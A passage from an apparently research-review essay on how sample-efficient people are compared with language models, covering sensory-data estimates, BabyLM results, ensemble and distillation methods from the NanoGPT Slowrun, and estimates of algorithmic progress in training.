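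The essay then corrects the inputs. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals that guinea-pig retinas produce in response to natural scenes, and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, where LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes see nearly the same thing, so the essay counts the second as adding only a fifth. The total is 12 million bits a second, or 300 terabytes over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12.

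Training corpora have also grown. Forty trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, so the 12-year-old has taken in only 4 times as much data. But much of the text is predictable, so it contains less information than its storage size suggests. If each token carries about 4 bits of information instead of the 16 used to store it, the corpus shrinks to 20 terabytes, and the child has taken in 15 times as much.

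Patel's estimate of sensory input is much lower than the essay's and hard to reconcile with it. He puts everything a person takes in by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so a model trained on 40 trillion would still have seen far more data. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, while matching 40 trillion would take more than 100,000 per waking second. The difference depends on how much of what the eye sends is new. A child who looks at the same kitchen every morning receives millions of bits a second but learns little from most of them. The essay acknowledges that its estimate includes this long-term repetition.

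The table uses a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, except in the last row.

| What is counted | Person | Model | Who received more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech by age 20, Frank's lower bound | 30 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 1,000,000 times |
| Speech by age 13, BabyLM's limit | 100 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 300,000 times |
| Speech and reading by adulthood, Patel | 200 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 150,000 times |
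| Speech and heavy reading by age 20, Frank | 400 million words | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 75,000 times |
| All senses by adulthood, within Patel's range | 100 billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, 400 times |
| Retinal output by age 12, against stored text | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Person, 4 times |
| Retinal output by age 12, against information in text | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Person, 15 times |
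| LeCun's original estimate, by age 4 | 1,150 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Person, 57 times |

### Blind and deafblind people

Patel argues that rich sensory input doesn't explain why people need so few words, because blind and deaf people get much less of it but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, made the same objection in a comment on the essay and extended it to deafblind people. Neither cites studies, though the claim is hard to dispute for most abilities.

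Byrnes recalled, without checking, that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a child born blind gets less than 3 terabytes by age 12, and the model has again received more data than the child, even counting only the information in its text. The essay's own guess is that the other senses together add about as much data as sight. If that is right, a blind child still gets 300 terabytes, and blindness is a much weaker test of the explanation.

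The objection works well against the idea that the quantity of visual data makes people intelligent, but less well against the idea that words are easier to learn alongside the things they refer to. A deafblind child still handles objects and other people, and a little of that experience might be as useful for learning as a lot of text. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a model that learned words from 61 hours of video and sound recorded by one child's head-mounted camera, about 1% of the child's waking hours over that period. But learning some words is far from general competence.

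Byrnes also points out that frontier models train on images, which the table leaves out. Counting a person's eyesight but only a model's text favours the person.

### Evolution as earlier training

Evolution, which Frank lists among his possible explanations, could count as an enormous training run before birth. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brains built to acquire it quickly.

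Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, which strengthens his objection. It has about 3 billion letters, and each carries two bits because there are four possible letters, so it has about 750 megabytes to specify the whole body. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the frontier, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 13,000 times as much.

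So evolution can't have stored anything like a pretrained network of that size. It could still have found a better way to learn, because a learning rule and innate rewards, such as curiosity, take up much less space than the knowledge they lead to. Patel accepts this and thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning within a lifetime. The essay makes a similar point, and adds that "evolution" is an incomplete answer because someone still has to work out what the genome specifies.

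The size of the genome matters for early warning too. If what evolution found is compact, a researcher could in principle write it as a short program, and the gap might close faster than past trends suggest. According to the essay, the code for a human-level learner might be only a few hundred lines long, but training it would probably take at least a thousand times more computation than a consumer graphics chip can supply.

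Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. Evolution might explain why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but even after pretraining, a model needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

### A bigger brain

Larger models need less data, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel compares the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons), of which there are about 100 trillion, with a model's 5 trillion parameters. The essay compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 15 to 20 times larger than these models.

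Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model 15 to 20 times the compute-optimal size needs about a quarter as much data. That would reduce a ratio of 150,000 to just under 40,000. A synapse may compute more than a parameter, and the essay cites a 2021 simulation in which a network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. But under this law even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh as much data, so brain size can explain most of the gap only if the law doesn't apply to brains.

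The essay suggests one reason why it might not. A lifetime provides little data, so evolution produced a huge network and a learning procedure suited to scarce data, while developers have had plenty of text and trained comparatively small models on it. Byrnes concedes that the picture of the brain as a gigantic language model "hangs together", but he rejects it, partly because, he says, the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models.

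### What people already know

An adult who picks up a new video game in minutes is using years of experience with other things. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this experience matters by altering a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, scattered other blocks as distractions and used background textures to hide which surfaces and ladders a player could use. In other versions, objects with the same function looked different from each other, or the whole game was rotated 90 degrees.

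Most of these changes made people much slower. Masking all the main visual cues to objects at once raised the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20, and players explored almost at random. An AI agent that learned by curiosity, tested on a smaller version of the game, did about as well without the cues to what objects were or what they were for, because it had never used them. But it slowed down when similar things stopped looking alike.

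Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. The true effect is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players understood that objects persist and that actions have effects. This result makes it seem unfair to compare an adult with an untrained network on a single task.

Prior knowledge does much less to explain the gap between the number of words a person encounters in a lifetime and the number in a training corpus. Both counts start from zero, so the person's total already includes any earlier language they learned from. Prior knowledge could explain that gap only if it came from the senses or from evolution.

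Some game-playing systems now learn from as little play as people do. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. By the essay's count, it beat the human score on 15 of them. On the detective game Private Eye, it scored 100, compared with nearly 70,000 for people. The essay attributes such failures to long games with few rewards, where people know what is worth exploring and the system has to learn it.

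Byrnes doubts that this comparison is fair either, because such systems need less real experience only by practising on simulated experience. If a chess program needed only a hundred real games but simulated 40 million, he would still count the 40 million. A person who replays a memory stops paying attention to the outside world, so replay replaces some experience instead of adding to it. The same objection applies to language models trained repeatedly on the same text.

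*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) examines whether children get better at learning as they go. It uses parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ (kappa). If κ is 1, every word of experience counts the same, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

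Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children. Their κ was around 1, and each proportional increase in data removed the same share of the remaining avoidable loss. The children's acceleration could come from maturing brains, or from using known words to work out new ones. Some of it may only reflect that older children are better at speaking. If a machine's learning did accelerate like this, its loss would fall faster with more data than a fixed scaling law predicts. A data multiplier measured at one dataset size would then understate the multiplier at larger sizes.

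### Learner drivers and self-driving cars

Patel compares a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the data used to train Waymo's and Tesla's cars. He says that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, to allow for prior knowledge, the companies have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data.

The essay gives distances that we can use to check Patel's range. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving system. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, those are 6.7 million and 333 million hours. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. The ratio of driving hours to waking hours is roughly 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla, so Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo's road driving. Including the billions of simulated miles that Waymo also trains on would raise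 its ratio. Both ratios could also be too high, because the companies may not train on every mile their cars drive. If we counted only the teenager's 20 hours, the ratios would be about 330,000 and 17 million.

The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to the computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at low precision, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. A small network may need far more data to drive well. The lack of a learned simulator can't explain the gap, because both companies already train their systems in one.

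Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data is unfair, but thinks a fairer comparison still favours the brain. He says that no existing general learning algorithm could drive like a person after training on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he argues, a company would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

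The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life, so if the prediction is right, a model need not use more data than a person to learn to drive. However, the model would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's current hardware offers. The author also agreed that learning to drive the way people do will take a few new algorithmic ideas.

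### Which part of the gap is real

Patel thinks most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and models is real. In his view, people are on a different scaling curve, which larger versions of today's models won't reach. The essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. It predicts that developers will close much of the rest with techniques researchers already know in outline, such as planning with learned simulators, and that most of these will require extra computation.

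Byrnes finds the comparison hard to pin down, but he thinks the brain is more sample-efficient and uses a kind of algorithm nobody has yet discovered. He has guessed that human-level AI could be trained on a single gaming graphics chip, based mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does and only partly on sample efficiency. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also sees a fundamental gap, according to the essay, but concludes that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close that gap. Byrnes commented that the two views are compatible, because someone could discover the algorithm next year or decades from now.

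The essay is more convincing on games and driving, where counting a person's earlier experience removes most of the headline ratio, but Patel is more convincing on language. Adjusting for brain size reduces the language ratio only by a factor of about four, the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model, and the abilities of blind people make it doubtful that visual data accounts for the rest. It is still unclear how much of the ratio would remain if people and models were compared at equal performance.

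These views lead to different expectations about warning signs. If the essay is right, sample efficiency should improve through a series of known techniques, and the extra computation would be visible. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could close much of the gap, and past trends would be little help in predicting when. The essay also argues that models could indefinitely remain a hundred times less data-efficient than people and still automate jobs quickly or gain dangerous capabilities. Someone watching only for the gap with humans to narrow would then get no warning.

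## How well do language models do when trained on little data?

A language model trained on about as many words as a child hears can learn much of English grammar, but it learns little about the world. In experiments with 100 to 200 million tokens, researchers have cut the data needed to reach a given loss by factors of roughly 4 to 13, mostly by using far more computation on each token.

### The BabyLM Challenge

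Entrants in the BabyLM challenge train a model on at most 100 million words (the "Strict" track) or 10 million ("Strict-Small"). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 32 models from 15 participants. That round also had a track for text with images and a new "Interaction" track, in which a larger teacher model gives the small one feedback.

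In 2025 the organisers capped for the first time the total number of words a model could train on, counting repeats. The limit was one billion words, or 100 million in Strict-Small. In 2024 they had seen models improve with more passes over the text, which favoured teams with more computing power. They also thought it implausible that a child learns by hearing the same thing dozens or hundreds of times.

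Several of the tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two or more texts. BLiMP uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". EWoK tests knowledge of the world in a similar way. In a test of entity tracking, the model reads about objects moving in and out of numbered boxes and has to pick the contents of one box from five options. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, differs in that each model first gets extra training on up to 10,000 examples per task.

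The 2025 round added tests of how closely models resemble people. One measures how well a model's preferred past tenses for invented verbs match those of human participants. For "veed", the options include "ved", "veeded" and "vode". Others check whether people read more slowly at words to which the model gives a low probability, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children. The organisers kept three tests secret until two weeks before the deadline so that nobody could tailor a model to them.

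They had hoped to replace the extra training for GLUE with prompts, but found that the models had seen too little text for reliable in-context learning. They cite research in which the parts of a network that support this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM models therefore lack one of the abilities that make large models useful, and we can't infer from their scores how soon a more efficient learner would acquire it.

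### What won and what failed

The table compares the 2025 winners with the organisers' baselines. Each score is an average over several tests, and higher is better.

| Track | Model | Language tasks | Likeness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | GPT-BERT, a 2024 winner | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Strict | Simple Diffusion, winner on language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| Strict | CLASS-IT, winner on likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
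| Strict | GPT-2 with ordinary training | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM, winner on language tasks | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| Strict-Small | MoEP, winner on likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-2 with ordinary training | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| Interaction | BLM, winner on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Interaction | Organisers' baseline | 54.1 | 20.4 |

Most of the successful models changed either the network or the task it learns from. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Its relative ELC-BERT, in which each layer learns which earlier layers to draw on, won the text-only tracks in 2023. Simple Diffusion also fills in blanks, as does AMLM, which puts them at the words that are hardest for the model to predict. MoEP divides its network into specialised parts. CLASS-IT, an exception, gave an ordinary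 small model further training on following instructions.

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words scored higher on the language tasks than GPT-2 trained on 100 million. By that measure it needed at most a tenth of the data, but this GPT-2 was a weak baseline, since the organisers describe its training as naive. With 100 million words, no 2025 entry matched GPT-BERT on the language tasks, and with 10 million the best entry beat it by one point.

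The most popular approach was a curriculum, in which the model trains on text in a planned order, often from easy to hard. As in the two earlier rounds, curricula did worse than changes to the network or the training task.

Adding images hasn't helped so far. No entry beat the organisers' image baselines in 2024, and the only 2025 entry scored 26.7 on visual tests, compared with 49.7 for the better baseline. The contest's design may be part of the problem, because entrants received images already converted into numbers by another network and couldn't train their own from scratch. One workshop paper did beat the baselines, using a model that adjusts how much it relies on the image for each word. These results therefore don't settle whether seeing things helps children learn words.

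In the Interaction track, BLM completes stories, and a Llama model with up to 8 billion parameters scores them for coherence, readability and creativity. BLM has no access to Llama's weights or word probabilities. It can take in at most 100 million words from outside and generate at most 100 million of its own. Even with Llama's feedback, BLM scored one point lower on the language tasks than a GPT-2 model trained in the ordinary way on 100 million words of human text, though its results were closer to people's on the tests of human likeness.

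In 2024, models trained with more compute tended to score better. With the 2025 cap on how much text models could read during training, Charpentier and colleagues found this relationship only in the Interaction track. This suggests that some of the earlier improvement came from teams having enough compute to make more passes over the data.

### How far the models are from people

On BLiMP, some models trained on at most 100 million words came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, they were behind both Llama and people. On EWoK, most scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing, which is unsurprising because a small collection of text leaves out most facts. A workshop paper tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, such as the rule to stay relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

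Entrants also had to submit copies of their models saved during training, so the organisers could see when each skill developed. Grammar scores on BLiMP rose throughout. Scores on the past tense of invented verbs didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve. Entity-tracking scores in the Strict track started high, fell and then recovered. An evaluator who tested these models after 10 million words would have seen progress in grammar but none on the invented verbs. A more efficient learner might start improving on the verbs after less text, but the evaluator couldn't work out when from its grammar scores.

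### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute and no limit like BabyLM's on rereading the text. They expect developers to face this problem because, by the estimates they cite, pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while the amount of web text grows by 3%.

With standard settings, the best loss they could reach was 3.75. More passes eventually made the model worse, as it began to memorise the text, and a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1. As described earlier, much stronger weight decay fixed this. Loss then fell smoothly as models grew, following the curve

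L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is almost 1, so each doubling of the model roughly halves the distance to 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters that distance is already less than 0.04, which explains why further growth would gain so little.

The figure of 3.43 is a fitted asymptote, the loss that an infinitely large model would reach if the curve continued. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their asymptotes because they want to know which is best when compute is unlimited. With a fixed compute budget, a recipe that does well early could look better than one that keeps improving for longer.

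They got below 3.43 by training several models instead of one larger model. The models in such an ensemble are trained on the same text, but each starts from different random weights and gets the text in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their outputs. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

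Kim and colleagues take their explanation from a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Text often contains several different clues to the same answer, and a single network tends to learn only one of them. Networks that start with different weights may learn different clues, and averaging their predictions uses all of those clues.

If this is right, the models that work best in an ensemble may not be the ones that work best alone. The researchers gave each member about twice as many passes over the training text and half as much weight decay, so that it fitted the text more closely. This lowered the predicted loss of an infinitely large ensemble of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. With infinitely large members as well, the predicted loss fell to 3.17. The 5.17-fold saving mentioned earlier comes from that last prediction, while the 3.75-fold saving came from a real ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter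 models.

Lower loss also came with higher benchmark scores. On three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, the best ensemble beat the best model with standard weight decay by 9% on average. The team chose its recipes before running any benchmarks, so it couldn't have tuned the recipes to them.

### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, which matters if people are going to use it. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, can cut most of this compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text without any prompt. They then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens.

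The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best previous single model of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the ensemble's size. It also beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size trained in the ordinary way.

More surprisingly, the same procedure worked with a single teacher no larger than its student, and the student's loss matched that limit. The teacher's text can't contain facts that were missing from the original text. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory suggests that the student combines what the teacher learned with what its own random starting point leads it to learn, as a small ensemble would. Other researchers have found that models trained on their own output get worse. Kim and colleagues say they avoided this by keeping the real text in the training data.

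### Mathematics with less data

Kim and colleagues reported the 17.5-fold saving in mathematics after further training Meta's Llama 3.2, an already pretrained 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematical text. Before this training, the model averaged 24.3% on the three maths tests. One model trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 35.8%, and two together averaged 38.8%. Four together averaged 40.4%, beating the single model trained on 73 billion tokens, and eight averaged only 0.2 points more than four.

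On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the eight models scored 53.0%, compared with 49.5% for the model trained on more data. They had almost no advantage on the harder MATH test, where the scores were 23.5% and 23.4%. The larger run didn't use smaller batches, so the saving over a well-tuned reference could be much smaller.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest based on many of these ideas. Its name plays on an older NanoGPT contest in which the fastest training run wins. Slowrun entrants all train on the same 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, and the lowest validation loss wins. Some tracks limit training to between 15 minutes and two hours on eight H100 chips. The "unlimited" track allows up to 64 chips for a week.

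The unlimited track moved quickly at first:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 |
| 4 March | Better network design | 3.185 |
| 5 March | 50% more training for each model | 3.166 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 |
| 13 March | Ten models that reuse some of their layers | 3.089 |
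| 19 March | More reuse of layers, larger models | 3.045 |
| 31 March | Twenty models and a better way to average them | 3.024 |
| 23 April | More models and several changes to training | 3.001 |

Over the first weeks, the organisers' estimate of the data saving rose from 2.4-fold to 5.5-fold, then to tenfold on 19 March. Q Labs reported that the tenfold result came from models of 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, which matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach.

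Reusing layers gives a network more computation without more parameters. In the tenfold entry, each model has 30 layers. Halfway through training, it starts running layers 15 to 24 four extra times before the last five. The organisers found it important not to repeat the last few layers.

About half of the progress didn't need an ensemble. In the one-hour track, where none of the record entries lists an ensemble, the loss fell from the same starting loss of 3.402 to 3.195 by 26 April, a fall of 0.21 compared with 0.40 in the unlimited track. Much of the one-hour track's improvement came from many small changes, such as shuffling the text differently and averaging a model's weights over the last part of training.

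Saving data took much more compute. The tenfold entry ran for about 44 hours on 16 chips, or roughly 700 chip-hours. According to Q Labs, the one-hour track allows 100 times the compute of a single pass with Nanochat, the standard training code the contest builds on. A single pass over 100 million tokens therefore takes about 0.08 chip-hours, and a pass over a billion tokens with the same model would take about 0.8, so the ensemble used almost 900 times as much compute as a standard pass over ten times as much text. If the standard model also had to be ten times larger to make good use of a billion tokens, the ratio would still be almost 90.

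The organisers' estimates may not all use the same reference, either. In an early *NanoGPT Slowrun* discussion, a reader asked why the contest used the speed contest's code as its reference, and was told that models trained with that code also learn more from their data than the original NanoGPT. The later estimates use Nanochat. If the Nanochat reference makes only one pass over its data, part of the tenfold saving comes from repeating the data. Kim and colleagues gave their reference as many passes as helped it, so their 3.75-fold saving is not directly comparable with the Slowrun's tenfold saving.

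### From ten to thirteen

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) builds an ensemble with less compute by saving many versions of one model during a single long run, instead of training every member from scratch. Every two passes through the data, the method raises the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, then lowers it again and saves a copy of the model. The high rate pushes the model away from its previous solution, and the low rate lets it settle into a new one.

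After the first few cycles, each version also learns from the one before it. The training text gives only the word that came next, but the previous version gives a probability for every possible word. After "she poured the tea into the", the text may continue with "cup", while the previous version also gives some probability to "mug" and almost none to "bicycle". The next version can therefore learn which other words would have been plausible. Without this step, the loss after 256 passes was 3.028 instead of 3.003.

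The last step is to choose how much weight to give each version's prediction, using text that none of them trained on. A version that does worse alone can be more useful to the ensemble if it gets different things right. When the researchers limited the ensemble to eight members, only two of the eight chosen were among the eight with the lowest individual loss.

The new method needed about 56 passes to match eight separately trained models that had used 256 between them. That count excludes the computation needed to get the previous version's predictions, though developers could store and reuse those. With 256 passes, Mandal and colleagues estimated a data saving of about 12-fold. In June 2026 they reported a 12.9-fold saving and a loss of 2.987, using 480 saved versions and 960 passes. Almost four times as much training therefore raised the data saving by less than a tenth.

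The reported saving on benchmarks is 16-fold. But the average score rose only from 64.4% for the separately trained models to 66.0%, and each test score had a standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, going from 256 to 960 passes lowered the score slightly and reduced the estimated saving from 17-fold to 14.7-fold. The loss gives a steadier estimate. However, contestants keep whatever changes lower the loss on the same validation text, so a little of the recorded progress may be luck.

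### Is a hundredfold saving close?

The contest's organisers have suggested that a hundredfold saving might be feasible by the end of 2026. In Mandal and colleagues' results, a fall in loss from 3.048 to 2.987 raised the saving from 10-fold to 12.9-fold, a factor of 1.29. If each further fall of that size raised the saving by the same factor, reaching 100-fold would take roughly eight more, or a total further fall in loss of almost 0.5. If the reference curve flattens like those Kim and colleagues fitted, a fall of about 0.4 might be enough.

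The loss fell by about 0.4 between the contest's first entry in February and the June result, mostly in the first three weeks. From 19 March to 23 April, the record improved by only 0.044. More passes and larger ensembles are therefore unlikely to produce a hundredfold saving in data by themselves. Even that saving would be far smaller than the roughly 150,000-fold difference between the amount of text a frontier model trains on and the amount an adult has taken in, though this difference doesn't compare learners at equal performance.

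### Would the savings carry over to large models?

Q Labs chose 100 million tokens because experiments at that size are affordable, and says it is an open question how well the winning techniques scale. The best evidence that such techniques scale is that Kim and colleagues found similar savings at four data sizes. But the largest was 1.6 billion tokens, and some recent models have trained on 25,000 times as much.

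A developer couldn't simply apply the same recipe to a frontier corpus. In the 200-million-token experiments, the largest models had seven parameters per token. At that ratio, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have 280 trillion parameters, 56 times Patel's rough figure for the largest current models. Each member of the ensemble would also have to read the corpus at least eight times.

Some of the gains might be easier to use in ordinary large runs. Mandal and colleagues saved four versions of a model near the end of a single pass through the data and combined their predictions, which lowered the loss from 3.802 to 3.765. Training separate models and combining them is a poor use of limited compute. With enough compute for four passes, one model trained for all four passes reached a loss of 3.365, while four models trained for one pass each reached 3.687 when combined.

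Whether developers can compress what they train also matters. In *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an online discussion of the tenfold result, sdpmas (2026), an organiser, wrote that an ensemble can easily be distilled into a single model. The 300-million-parameter experiment supports this, although the distilled model lost 17% of the improvement. Mandal and colleagues didn't try to compress their ensemble, whose best result in the 256-pass experiment came from running 128 versions at once. Without compression, a developer would need 128 times as much computation for each answer as with a single version.

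These methods look most useful for specialised data that is scarce or expensive. In the same discussion as sdpmas, one participant objected that companies already make up for a lack of text by generating more of it. Another replied that companies also pay experts about $100 an hour to write solutions, and that it makes sense to get as much as possible out of such data. The maths experiment supports this reply, because it started with a model that had already learned a great deal and reduced only the additional data the model needed.

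The same could be true of some dangerous skills, since written material on hands-on laboratory work is scarce. But the amount of data a method saves on web text doesn't reliably predict how much it will save in a particular field. Strong weight decay, which helped a lot on web text, didn't help when Kim and colleagues tried it on mathematics. To find out how much laboratory text a method would save, an evaluator would have to test it on laboratory text.

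## How fast is training getting more efficient?

The Slowrun's savings came from one contest within a few months. To judge whether such a gain is unusual, we need to know how quickly training normally becomes more efficient. Nearly all long-run estimates measure compute instead of data. They track algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Published figures range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, mainly because researchers hold different things fixed.

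### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest method tracks how much training compute models use to reach a fixed test score. A researcher finds the first model that reached the score, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. If the researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, the points should fall roughly on a line, and its slope gives the rate of progress. For example, if the least compute used to reach the score was 10^24 operations one year and 10^23 the next, training became ten times more efficient.

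Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. For models released from 2023 to 2025, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Each score level had its own line, showing how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted most was about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halved every two months. For the following year, Scher expected a decline of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

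This is a measure of catch-up progress, or how efficiently developers can match a score that someone has already reached. It does not measure how fast the best models improve.

The trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold every month, or 240-million-fold a year.

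The model that reaches a given score with the least training compute at any date is also likely to be unusual. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models to separate progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular developers and models. It predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from its training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year.

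In the same data, the least compute used by any model that reached a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Shared progress accounts for only part of this. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A trend line through the models that used the least compute mixes these differences with progress over time.

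### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Instead of picking out the cheapest models, they fitted all of them at once with a version of the Chinchilla law in which both penalties shrink over time:

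L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods reduce the two penalties. The data were too noisy to estimate E, the loss that no model can avoid, so the formula leaves it out.

After t years, D tokens are as effective as D × e^(bt/β) tokens were at the start. The effectiveness of each token therefore doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. The same calculation with a and α gives the doubling time for parameters. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, multiplying the savings in tokens and parameters gives the saving in compute.

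Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. After correcting errors in the data and allowing more for disagreement between versions of the model, they still report a halving time of about 8 months in the published paper, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. An 8-month halving time means the compute needed falls 2.8-fold each year, and the interval corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

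Their estimate implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold if extended from 2014 to 2023, but they point out that their dataset doesn't directly show even a 10,000-fold saving.

The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which the 809-model study contradicts. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. For example, if developers with more compute also have better methods, the fit can't separate the two effects. Ho accepts that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

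### Two changes that matter more at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements included changes to how the model tracks word order, keeps its internal values in range and updates its weights. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

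They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before transformers. All the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Improvements that help individually can overlap, so multiplying published gains overstates progress.

Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformers' advantage grew as the target loss got lower. They needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach one loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extending the two curves to the compute used in large 2023 training runs, they estimated a 352-fold advantage.

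The other change that matters more at scale is how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that favoured larger models trained on relatively little text. The Chinchilla law corrected it in 2022. The correction made little difference to small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.6 for all the other changes they counted combined.

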